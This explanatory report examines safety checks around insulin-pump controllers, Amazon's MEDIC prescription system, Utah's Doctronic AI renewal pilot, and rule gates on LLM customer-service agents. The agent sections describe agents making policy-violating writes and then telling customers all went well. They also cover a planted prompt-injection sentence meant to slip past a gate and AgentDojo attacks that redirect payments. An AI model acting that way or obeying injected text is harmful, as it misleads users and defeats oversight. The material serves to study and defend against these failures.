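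Their monitor has 12 rules that check a command against the patient's condition. One forbids an increase in insulin if glucose is below target and falling and insulin on board is already too high and rising. Another requires the pump to stop if glucose is below a threshold. A fixed maximum dose doesn't take the patient's condition into account, and the same dose may be right at a glucose level of 200 mg/dL and dangerous at 80. The researchers wrote the form of the rules by hand and used data from the faulty runs to fit the thresholds to each patient.

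The monitor prevented 54% of the hazards. This measure is close to hazard coverage as defined earlier, but Zhou and colleagues use that term for the share of faults that lead to a hazard. They report that the monitor had fewer misses and false alarms than several others, including some based on medical guidelines and others on neural networks, and that its average F1 score was up to 1.4 times as high.

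The F1 score combines the share of hazards that a monitor detects with the share of its alarms that are correct, so very different monitors can have the same score. A monitor that detects 60% of hazards with 90% of its alarms correct has an F1 score of 0.72, the same as one that detects 90% of hazards with 60% of its alarms correct. The second may be much better for a patient at risk of fatally low blood sugar.

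Detecting a hazard also isn't enough to prevent it, because a late alarm can't remove insulin from the body. The monitor also responded crudely, stopping delivery if it predicted too much insulin and giving a fixed maximum dose if it predicted too little. This made the comparison between monitors fair, but in a real pump, a false alarm that triggered the maximum dose would be dangerous. Zhou and colleagues included hazards caused by needless corrections in their measure of average risk.

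The 54% applies to sudden faults in conventional controllers, whereas a network's mistakes may look more like ordinary doses at the wrong time.

### A wrong reading and a meal entered twice

A wrong sensor reading can mislead both the controller and its checker. Zhou and colleagues assumed that the monitor receives correct sensor data, and Venugopalan and colleagues left attacks on the sensor out of their study. Blauw and colleagues class a sensor error of 40% or more as large. If a sensor reads 40% too high, a true glucose of 100 mg/dL appears as 140. For a patient whose target is 100 mg/dL and whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL for each unit of insulin, the controller then calculates an extra 0.8 units.

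That dose takes the true glucose to about 60 mg/dL. The dose is far below the 3.0 U maximum in Zhang and colleagues' study, and their limit on change would only spread it over two steps. The daytime cap on insulin on board in the earlier example would allow 0.6 U at first and the rest later. Low-glucose suspension doesn't help, because the sensor still shows 84 when the true value is 60. If the pump suspends delivery at a reading of 70, the true glucose has to fall to 50 first. A second sensor could reveal the error, but the patient would have to wear it and replace it regularly.

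Most commercial systems rely on users to enter their meals, and people often misjudge the carbohydrates or forget the entry, according to *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*. If a patient who needs 1 U for every 10 g of carbohydrate enters a 60 g meal twice, the pump delivers 12 U instead of 6 U. A limit of 10 U per dose would allow both doses, but the extra 6 U is enough to lower glucose by 300 mg/dL.

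A cap on insulin on board has to make an exception for meals, since even a correct meal dose would exceed it. In Bertachi and colleagues' design, the pump then withholds other insulin until the total is back under the cap. At a background rate of 1 U an hour, withholding insulin would take six hours to offset an extra 6 U, and the patient could be unconscious by then.

GlucOS has two further checks, but neither is designed for this mistake. One compares the commands that reach the pump with those the main program issued. In a test with a pump attached to a stuffed animal, it caught every command that the researchers added, dropped or altered. It would stop faulty software from sending one 3 U dose twice, but it would miss a meal that a person enters twice, because the main program does issue both commands.

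The other check stops insulin if glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than GlucOS predicts. This can catch the effects of exercise or of a pump accidentally delivering insulin into a vein. A double meal dose would probably pass, because the prediction includes the extra insulin and so already shows a steep fall.

A simple rule could catch many double entries by asking for confirmation when someone enters the same meal twice within half an hour. Responding to a false alarm would take a few seconds, but people who often eat second helpings might learn to confirm without reading.

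Systems that detect meals automatically avoid double entries but make other errors. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that recognised 83.3% of meals, after 25.9 minutes on average. About one in six of its detections was false, and a false detection can trigger a meal dose when there is no meal. Missed meals can also lead to low glucose. When Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated patients a 90 g meal without entering it in the controller, glucose peaked at 324 mg/dL. Time below 70 mg/dL also rose, from 3.8% to 6.9%, probably because the late insulin kept working after the meal's effect had passed.

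### Approved pumps and networks in trials

Approved systems use more traditional controllers. The review *Closed-loop therapy* lists six approved systems in clinical use. Most use model predictive control, fuzzy logic (graded if-then rules) or a formula that responds to the size, duration and rate of change of the glucose error. All six require users to announce meals. Venugopalan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no automated insulin system used deep neural networks, although some used simpler statistical methods such as linear regression.

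Tandem Diabetes Care sells Control-IQ, a system designed at the University of Virginia that US regulators have approved for people aged two and over. It is separate from the university's neural network, according to UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*. Medtronic, another pump maker, has completed a feasibility study of meal prediction and of a "digital twin" that adapts insulin delivery, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Feasibility Studies of Personalized Closed Loop*. Other designs have run only in simulation. In *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) put a separate safety module after their network, and their simulated patients had no episodes of severely low blood sugar.

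Rodrigues and colleagues found seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing, including the AIDANET trial. None found an increase in severe low blood sugar, but the trials were mostly small and short. In one, software recommended doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and doctors adopted 98.9% of the recommendations. The patients did about as well as those whose doses were chosen by senior specialists, which suggests that the recommendations were good but doesn't show how reliably the doctors would have caught a bad one.

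AIDANET is now in longer trials. According to UCSF, one is for children aged 6 to 13 and uses a modified version of Tandem's Mobi pump. Tundra Space's *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET* describes another, for adults at home, which began in September 2025 with a planned enrolment of 40. Each participant wears the equipment for four months. Even if all 40 used the network throughout and none had a severe low, the true rate of severe lows could still be as high as about one per person every four years.

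## Prescriptions: Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC and Utah's renewal pilot

Several people handle a prescription before the patient takes the drug, so pharmacy software can leave a difficult case to a person. This is a much better fallback than stopping an insulin pump, which delivers a dose within minutes. Amazon's online pharmacy built a system called MEDIC ("medication direction copilot") that relies heavily on this fallback. In Utah, software from the company Doctronic has a larger role, because it recommends whether to renew a prescription.

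MEDIC writes the directions that tell a patient how to take a medicine. Doctors often abbreviate these, and a pharmacy technician retypes them in plain English. A pharmacist then checks the technician's version and sends it back if it is wrong. An error that the pharmacist catches before it reaches the patient counts as a *near-miss*. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, give the example of methotrexate, which may kill a patient if a technician retypes "once weekly" as "once daily".

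### One direction in three stages

Suppose a doctor writes "1 tab po qd for pain" (an invented note in common abbreviations). MEDIC turns it into a full sentence as follows:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewriting | 1 tablet by mouth once daily for pain |
| Extraction | dose: 1 tablet; route: by mouth; frequency: once daily; reason: for pain |
| Assembly | Take 1 tablet by mouth once daily for pain |

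Hundreds of hand-written rules do the rewriting. They expand abbreviations and correct typing errors.

The learned part is extraction, in which a small language model called DistilBERT labels each part of the direction as a verb, dose, route, frequency or one of five kinds of extra information. It can mislabel what the doctor wrote, but it can't invent an instruction because it doesn't generate text. Pais and colleagues trained it on 1,000 directions that experts had labelled, plus 10,000 artificial ones made by recombining their parts. On another 10,000 artificial directions, it mislabelled 6 of 160,484 parts. That result overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers generated the test directions in the same way as the artificial training ones.

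To assemble the directions, MEDIC looks up the drug in a *medication catalogue*, which lists the parts the directions need and, for some parts, the correct value. The doctor's note had no verb, so MEDIC adds "take" from the catalogue and puts the parts in a standard order.

### Five reasons to stop

MEDIC applies five hand-written rules before the technician sees the result. The first two examples below are based on examples in the paper, and the others are invented.

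| MEDIC stops if | Example |
|---|---|
| a part conflicts with the catalogue | "apply", for a drug that comes as a tablet |
| a part has more than one value | one tablet in the morning and two at bedtime |
| there is a dose but no verb, for a drug that needs one | "2 puffs twice daily", when the catalogue has no verb to add |
| there is no frequency | "take one tablet by mouth" |
| there is no dose, and the drug is a tablet or capsule | "take by mouth twice daily" |

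If any rule fires, MEDIC makes no suggestion and the technician types the direction unaided. In a test on 1,200 prescriptions, the five rules together blocked suggestions for about 20%. Amazon rounded that share to the nearest 20% for confidentiality, so the true figure could be from 10% to 30%. Pais and colleagues describe the catalogue as critical to blocking these suggestions.

The rules test whether a direction is complete and consistent, which is easier than testing whether it is right. If MEDIC misread "weekly" as "daily" in a methotrexate prescription, the direction would still have one verb, one dose and one frequency, so it would pass all five rules unless the catalogue listed a frequency for that drug. If the doctor wrote "daily" by mistake, the extraction model would probably copy it, because Pais and colleagues trained the model to record exactly what the prescriber wrote. In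 both cases, the patient's safety depends on the technician and the pharmacist catching the error.

### Fewer errors by declining hard cases

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with a larger language model, T5, which they had trained on 1.5 million pairs of doctors' notes and finished directions. T5 wrote the whole direction and had no stop rules. Reviewers counted the suggestions that would have led to a near-miss if a technician had used them.

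T5 made 1.51 times as many of these errors as MEDIC. But on the prescriptions that MEDIC's rules let through, T5 made only 0.58 times as many. Amazon didn't release the actual error counts, but these two ratios are enough to fill in a table if MEDIC's errors are set at 100:

| | Cases MEDIC answered (about 80%) | Cases MEDIC declined (about 20%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIC | 100 | 0 | 100 |
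| T5 without rules | 58 | 93 | 151 |

T5 produced better output than MEDIC in the cases both systems answered. MEDIC did better overall only because it declined some cases, and T5 was roughly six times as likely to make an error on those cases as on the rest. T5's confidence scores stayed high on these hard cases, so a rule that stopped it whenever its confidence was low would have missed many of the errors.

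The table also gives a rough estimate of the five rules' hazard coverage. If Amazon had used them to decide when T5 could answer, they would have stopped 93 of T5's 151 errors, or about 62%. That would have left 58 errors, compared with MEDIC's 100, so on these figures the best design is the larger model with MEDIC's rules around it. The uncertainty is considerable, though, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.03 to 2.31 for the overall ratio and 0.33 to 0.92 for the ratio among answered cases.

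The zero in the table is generous to MEDIC. When MEDIC declines, a technician has to write the direction, and technicians make mistakes too, perhaps more often with confusing notes. If they made more than 51 errors in the declined cases, or a little over half as many as T5, MEDIC would lose its advantage. (This assumes that technicians would otherwise accept every suggestion from T5.)

MEDIC's lead is also less certain for the errors that matter most. Pais and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two systems in wrong doses and frequencies, or in errors that pharmacists rated as clinically severe.

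MEDIC declines hard cases, but that doesn't explain all of its results. Claude 2.1, a general-purpose model from 2023, made 4.38 times as many errors as MEDIC even after seeing ten examples. It also made over four times as many severe errors in the cases MEDIC answered. It once added an extra dose of insulin at bedtime, which could have been lethal. Claude 2.1 is obsolete, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

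### A third fewer near-misses in use

Amazon then tested MEDIC in its working pharmacy, and near-misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). MEDIC replaced an older system that combined hand-written rules with machine learning, so the 33% doesn't measure the benefit over technicians working without software.

MEDIC offered suggestions 18.3% more often than the older system. It therefore can't have reduced near-misses just by declining more cases, though it may have declined different ones. Technicians also accepted more of its suggestions and edited them less.

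The trial compared the periods before and after the change without a control group, a limitation that Pais and colleagues acknowledge. Anything else that changed at the same time, such as the mix of drugs or staff experience, could account for part of the fall. MEDIC also changed during the trial, because specialists reviewed rejected suggestions and used them to improve it.

Near-misses include only the errors that pharmacists catch. Suppose pharmacists caught 90% of errors before the change but only 60% afterward, because they had come to trust the tidier directions. If technicians made as many errors as before, near-misses would fall by a third while more errors reached patients. There is no evidence that this happened at Amazon, but a count of near-misses can't rule it out. Amazon could check by having a second pharmacist review a random sample of approved directions.

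### When the catalogue is wrong

MEDIC also checks technicians' work. It extracts the parts of the doctor's note and of the technician's version, compares them and flags any difference in meaning. If the doctor prescribed one tablet and the technician types "take two tablets", a warning appears before the technician finishes the sentence.

Pais and colleagues tested this function on 795 past errors that pharmacists had sent back, and it flagged 95.1% of them. This measures hazard coverage only for errors that pharmacists had noticed, though a second check would be most valuable for the ones they overlooked. Pais and colleagues also give no false-alarm rate.

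Most of the weakness was in flagging wrong verbs and wrong dose forms, mainly because the catalogue was incomplete. Performance in the working pharmacy was also lower than the offline figure. Pais and colleagues attribute this to unpredictable human behaviour, limits of the system and poor data, but do not say how large the gap was.

Amazon builds the catalogue by combining two public US drug databases with its own, and it updates the public data daily. The public databases cover about 99% of the drugs it sells. But the catalogue can still cause errors in several ways.

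If an entry is missing, the rule against conflicts has nothing to compare, so it can't fire. The software doesn't fail visibly, and a test that runs every line of the rule would still pass.

If an entry is wrong, the rule blocks correct directions. Technicians will probably notice this, because suggestions for that drug stop appearing.

A wrong catalogue entry does the most harm when the doctor's note is incomplete. Suppose patients must chew a certain tablet but the catalogue lists "take". If the doctor leaves out the verb, MEDIC inserts "take" from the catalogue. The rule against conflicts then misses the error because it compares the direction with the same catalogue. Similarly, a shared camera fault can affect both a car's planner and its checker.

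### A fixed list of drugs in Utah

Doctronic's AI takes part in choosing the treatment, whereas MEDIC is used after a doctor has chosen it. A patient in Utah whose prescription has run out can ask Doctronic's AI for another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. State and federal law don't normally allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the pilot in January as the first of its kind in the country.

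The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The software checks the name and reads the drug and dose.
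3. The software looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
4. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, how well it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The AI recommends renewal or refers the case to a physician.

The AI may renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190, and may not start or change a treatment. The list excludes controlled substances, which include many addictive drugs, and the state says the system has hard stops to prevent it from dispensing them. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician.

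Rules like these are easy to verify, since a program only has to look up a name in a list. They resemble the gates that some companies put on a language model's tool calls. But the AI, not these rules, judges whether a listed drug is still right for a particular patient, and it also makes many of the decisions to refer a case. For example, the agreement requires referral when a case is too complex, but the AI has to recognise that it is. Doctronic also has another language model review the conversations.

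Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any time. Doctronic marks each renewal as AI-generated so the pharmacist can take that into account when reviewing it.

### Do physicians agree 91% or 97% of the time?

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, which draws on the state's data sheet, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. A physician reviewed every recommendation before any prescription went to a pharmacy.

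Some accounts of the results say physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and others say 97%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains both figures. The first physician agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. A second physician reviewed that 9% and considered most of the renewals appropriate, so at least one of the two agreed with the AI in 97% of cases.

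The 91% is the better measure of agreement. Physicians gave second opinions only when the first physician objected, so those opinions could only raise the figure. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved renewals and objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have agreed with the AI in only about 83% of cases. The 97% is still useful because it shows that physicians disagree with each other about many of the objections. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, the State of Utah likewise reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

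The choice of figure matters a good deal for estimating what the AI fails to refer. Physicians agreed with 69% of its referrals and considered the other 31% overly cautious. Out of 1,000 requests, that gives:

| | First physician would renew | First physician wants more information or agrees with the referral |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI refers to a physician | 87 | 193 |

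If the first physician was always right, 258 cases needed a closer look. The AI referred 193 of them (75%) and missed 65, and it also referred about 12% of the cases that needed no referral. If the AI's recommendation was wrong only when neither physician accepted it, it missed about 22 cases, and the share it referred rises to 90%.

These percentages measure referrals, and a case that needs another laboratory test isn't necessarily dangerous. After about three months, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its pilot page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements it analysed as "minor-to-moderate" at most. But the sample was small, and the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

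Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, given how many referrals were overly cautious. That would reduce needless referrals, but it would probably also let through more cases that need a physician. The published figures wouldn't apply to the retuned system. The state's AI office welcomed the caution and wrote that it wasn't in a hurry to reduce it.

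### What a record of dispensed drugs leaves out

Amazon's catalogue describes drugs, whereas Doctronic's system also needs facts about the patient. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) said that, compared with a full health record, the Surescripts record is a "fill record" rather than a "clinical narrative". It doesn't reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses or pregnancy. If a doctor tells a patient to stop taking a drug, the prescription may still look active.

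Suppose a patient takes escitalopram, an antidepressant on the list, and another doctor has recently diagnosed bipolar disorder. This type of drug can trigger mania, so the diagnosis is a reason to reconsider it. The photo matches the patient's name, Surescripts shows no change of dose, and every fixed rule allows the renewal. The AI can catch the problem only if the patient mentions the diagnosis when answering its questions. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical board, noted in May that patients may leave things out intentionally or by accident (Utah Medical Board (2026) minutes).

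The office considered requiring patients to provide a full health record or attend a video appointment, encouraging them to do one or the other, or changing nothing. It chose to encourage them. By one estimate, about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement might shut out the people who need the service most.

It also argued that ordinary practice is often no better. Utah's pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill of some drugs without the prescriber's approval, and busy clinics often approve renewals with little review. The comparison is fair, but the office conceded its main weakness, which is that changes in a patient's health matter most in long-term treatment, and a pharmacist or emergency doctor who meets the patient has information that a text conversation lacks.

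It also argued that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of the diabetes drug metformin, since the same memo mentions kidney tests as relevant to it.

The office did propose stricter rules for certain drugs:

- **Flecainide**, which treats irregular heartbeats, should come off the list.
- **Three drugs that prevent blood clots** (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel) should require questions about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" sends the case to a physician. Current laboratory results must also be on file.
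- **Steroids** such as prednisone should have no automatic renewal for short courses.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a blood-pressure drug, should require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

These rules are proper plausibility checks because a program can test whether a patient answered "yes" or whether a result is on file without judging how complex the case is. Clinicians on two state boards had raised concerns about these drugs after the pilot began, so the rules came from outside criticism rather than measured errors. The state later told the medical board that it had removed one drug, presumably flecainide.

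Refusing a renewal is also risky, since a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. The office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. When MEDIC declines, a technician is already working on the prescription, but a patient whom Doctronic refers has to wait for a physician. For some drugs, the better fallback might be a short supply to cover the wait, like the emergency refills pharmacists can already give.

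### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. It objected that the state had told it about the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that every refill is a clinical decision, because a physician may need to change the dose, look for side effects or notice that a drug no longer works. Patients who renew without this review could stay on the wrong treatment for years.

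The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. Officials also complained that 11 of the 14 board members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. The board unanimously ratified the letter at a public meeting in May.

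The state's reply answers the demand for an immediate suspension well, because the AI wasn't yet issuing anything by itself. It doesn't address the board's medical argument about what happens when physicians stop reviewing each case. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that his office and the board had since set up a joint working group.

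An outside security test found potential weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system. The AI office concluded that the system's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, but that conclusion doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse it. For them, the hard stops on controlled substances matter more.

### Still in the first phase

The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

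| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | first 250 | every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | next 1,000 | every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | all later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement requires a review of every decision in phase two, and the state's letter to the board also describes physician review soon after each prescription. Fierce Healthcare reports that 10% of cases are reviewed in phase two, but that figure probably belongs to phase three.

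The pilot was still in phase one in about August 2026, seven months after its launch, and Utah doesn't appear to have announced a move to phase two since. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots, alongside newer ones from Legion, Nolla and August AI. The agreement's original one-year term ended that month, though it allowed one extension of up to a year.

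The state told the board that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two begins. The agreement lists what Doctronic has to measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewal among 250 patients with one renewal each, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. If they found none among another 1,000 patients, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%, or one in 400.

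In phase three, physicians would see few of the AI's mistakes. At the rates in the published results, about 22 of every 1,000 requests would end in a renewal that neither physician had accepted in phase one. A monthly sample of 5–10% would include one or two of these, probably after the patients had received the drug. The doctor who first prescribed it might not notice either, because Doctronic sends its renewals to Surescripts without alerting that doctor and leaves it to patients to do so, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

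## Language-model agents: rules that check each tool call

Developers build gates much like Doctronic's drug list around language-model agents that do office work, such as booking flights or paying refunds. These agents act through tool calls, so a gate can check each call before it runs.

These calls are easier to check than a steering angle in one respect, because the gate can look up most of the facts it needs in the company's database instead of recognising them in a camera image. But the rules come from policy documents written for people, which are often vague or incomplete.

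### An airline agent and its rulebook

Much of the research uses the airline part of *τ²-bench* ("tau-squared bench"), a test for customer-service agents that Barres and colleagues published in 2025. In each of the 50 airline tasks, the agent chats with a simulated customer played by a second language model. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists 14 tools for the agent. Six of them change data by booking or cancelling a reservation, changing its flights, bags or passengers, or issuing a travel certificate. Researchers refer to calls to these six tools as *writes*. The other eight look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a person.

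The agent also receives a 167-line policy in ordinary English. For example, a booking can have at most five passengers, and the agent needs an explicit "yes" from the customer before it changes anything.

Some tasks require the agent to change the database, and others require it to refuse the request. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that the agent passes only if the database's final state is correct and certain statements about the conversation are true.

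The airline's tools don't enforce the policy. The cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the fare doesn't allow cancellation. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports that 78% of observed failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. The agent may then tell the customer that everything went well.

### A gate for basic-economy bookings

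One sentence in the policy is "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." A gate for it could look like this:

```
gate(call, database):
    if call.tool is not update_reservation_flights:
        allow
    booking = database.find(call.reservation_id)
    if booking.cabin is "basic economy":
        block: "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
    allow
```

Suppose a customer with a basic-economy ticket wants to fly a day later, and the agent calls `update_reservation_flights` with the new flights. The gate looks up the reservation, finds that it is basic economy and blocks the call. The database doesn't change. The agent receives the message instead of the tool's usual result, and can then refuse the request or look for another solution.

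A second customer wants to keep the same flights but pay for a better cabin. The policy allows this even for basic economy. However, the agent has to use the same tool to change the cabin, so the gate blocks the upgrade too. The condition should have been:

```
    if booking.cabin is "basic economy"
       and call.flights differ from booking.flights:
```

The correction also matters to the first customer, who may upgrade and then change the flights. This is the expected order in one of the 50 tasks. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), an agent tried to change the flights before upgrading the cabin, and the gate correctly blocked the change because the upgrade had to come first.

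### Four hand-written gates

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates in Python and put them around GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model. They later counted each blocked call as correctly blocked if the benchmark's reference solution did not include the call.

| Gate | What it blocks | Blocks | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | cancelling a booking that doesn't qualify | 161 | 161 |
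| Read first | changing a record the agent hasn't looked up | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | charging wrongly for bags, or removing them | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

With the gates, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 new runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came in the 26 tasks where a gate intervened at least once, and the change in the other 24 could be due to chance.

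Blocking a call can raise the success rate because a forbidden write usually makes the task fail. If the gate stops the write, the agent can still complete the task correctly, which may mean making no change. In one task, the customer gives a false account of a booking to get it cancelled. The gate checks the database rather than relying on the customer's account. Agents passed all 16 attempts with the gate and at most one in 16 without it.

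A gate can't make the agent find a permitted solution, though. In another task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

Nearly all of the baggage gate's blocks were false alarms. When Reddy and colleagues removed gates one at a time from a larger set that also included a basic economy gate, success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate. Removing any one of the others raised it by a few points. Their software also lets a call through if a gate crashes, which avoids some false alarms but means that a bug in a gate can remove its protection unnoticed.

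The researchers tested the gates on the same tasks they could see when writing the rules, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. They also didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would help as much. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they ran that experiment only once.

In the retail part of the benchmark, similar gates brought no improvement. The retail tools already reject many forbidden changes, so the gates mostly duplicated those checks. A company that controls its tools could therefore build the rules into them.

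### Gates that read an incomplete summary

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found no significant benefit from gates on the same benchmark. The study covered 2,160 airline and retail conversations. Without gates, the agents made a forbidden write in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones.

Im's gates were quite different from those of Reddy and colleagues. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, decided whether each write was acceptable, but it couldn't read the database. It received a digest of the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters. If the digest was still too long, the software kept only eight messages.

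In one retail conversation, a customer made a legitimate request to change an order. The gate rejected it five times, mostly because nothing confirmed that the order was still pending. The tool's result included the order's status at character 950, but the software had cut the result off before that point. Code that read the status directly from the database could not have made this mistake. In another conversation, the digest had left out the messages in which the customer proved their identity.

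The gates also had less power to stop a write. In the mildest of three versions, the software recorded a rejection and ran the call anyway. In the second, the agent could revise a rejected call twice, and then the last revision ran even if the gate rejected it too. Only the third version blocked rejected calls.

The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Im's result shows that a gate can fail because of the evidence it receives, but it provides little evidence about code that reads the right record. It also doesn't prove that Im's gates were useless. With the smaller agent on airline tasks, 11 pairs of runs had a forbidden write only in the run without gates, and 4 pairs had one only in the run with the strictest gates. That difference could easily be chance, but the gates may also have had a real benefit that the study was too small to confirm.

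### Turning a policy into rules

Writing every gate by hand is slow, and someone has to revise the code whenever the policy changes. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, which ordinary code then checks.

The language model reads each clause and selects a condition from a list that people have prepared, such as "the cabin is basic economy", along with the tools the condition applies to. NOMOS runs this step five times and keeps only the rules that most of the runs produce. The finished gate doesn't use the language model, so it checks each tool call in microseconds and always gives the same result for the same facts.

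Many of the proposed rules couldn't work. NOMOS found structural defects in 29 of 79 airline candidates and 7 of 53 retail candidates, including these:

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule blocks its own solution | Customers must identify themselves before any action, including the lookup that identifies them. |
| The rule covers harmless tools | The agent needs the customer's consent to check a flight's status. |
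| The rule needs a missing input | The condition depends on a value that the tool doesn't receive. |
| No tool can satisfy the rule | The airline agent must authenticate the customer but has no tool for it. |

Simple code can find all four, because it only has to compare each rule with the list of tools and their inputs. When Yu and colleagues turned these checks off, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules could never work properly. With the checks on, the airline policy produced 10 usable rules.

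A rule can pass all these checks and still mean the opposite of the policy. In a third domain, telecoms, the policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The language model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. NOMOS caught the mistake by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

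This replay flags a rule only if the rule blocks at least 90% of such calls to a tool. It didn't flag the airline rule for basic economy, even though that rule had the same error as the first version of the gate above and blocked legitimate cabin upgrades.

### Why the agent's own statements don't count

NOMOS takes facts only from the fields in tool results and the customer's own messages, not from the agent's claims. An attacker could plant a sentence such as "the user has approved this transfer" in a document, and the agent might repeat it as fact. If the gate relied on the agent's claims, that sentence would be enough to get around the rule.

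NOMOS also lets each "yes" from the customer authorise only one write attempt. In one conversation, a customer approved a booking, but a formatting error made the call fail. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the approval, and the agent transferred the customer to a person. Yu and colleagues defend this strictness because a retry might differ from what the customer approved. Here the customer had already agreed to the same booking, so blocking the retry probably only annoyed them.

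### What the 66.3% counts

Yu and colleagues report that 66.3% of an unprotected agent's writes violated the airline policy. Of 353 writes in 250 conversations, 234 broke at least one of 16 hand-written reference rules. The share of conversations with a violation could differ from this share of writes. The agent used a fairly small model with 26 billion parameters.

The share also depends on how one reads the policy, because many violations were second changes that the agent made after a single "yes". If one "yes" may cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the share drops to 36.8%.

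With the gate, 3 of 116 writes (2.6%) broke a reference rule. But the agent made far fewer writes in those conversations, so the two percentages don't measure how many violations the gate stopped. Replaying the unprotected conversations gives a better estimate of hazard coverage. The ten compiled rules would have refused 228 of the 234 violations (97.4%).

That estimate is only as accurate as the reference rules, which contain the same mistake about cabin upgrades. Ten of the 234 "violations" were cabin changes that broke no other rule, so the estimate counts the gate as correct when it refuses changes the policy allows. openpilot had a similar problem when the same unsuitable limit appeared in both its code and its tests.

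Task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though that difference alone was not statistically significant. With a second model, Llama 3.3, it rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, while the number of writes fell from 413 to 28. The gated Llama agent passed 117 of 250 runs, so at least 89 of those passes involved no writes. Making few writes works well on a benchmark with many requests that the agent should refuse. A real airline whose customers mostly ask for permitted changes might see a much smaller benefit.

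### Bad policies, faithfully enforced

A gate applies a rule without checking whether the result makes sense. The sentence about basic economy causes no trouble for an employee who has read the rest of the policy, but a gate that enforces that sentence alone would block actions that the policy allows.

A policy can also permit harmful actions. Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on *AgentDojo*, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote their own. In the banking tasks, the agent could pay only people whom the user had named or who already appeared in the transaction history. This cut the attackers' success rate from 46.5% to zero. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the hidden instructions still led the agent to pay someone in the transaction history, which the policy allowed.

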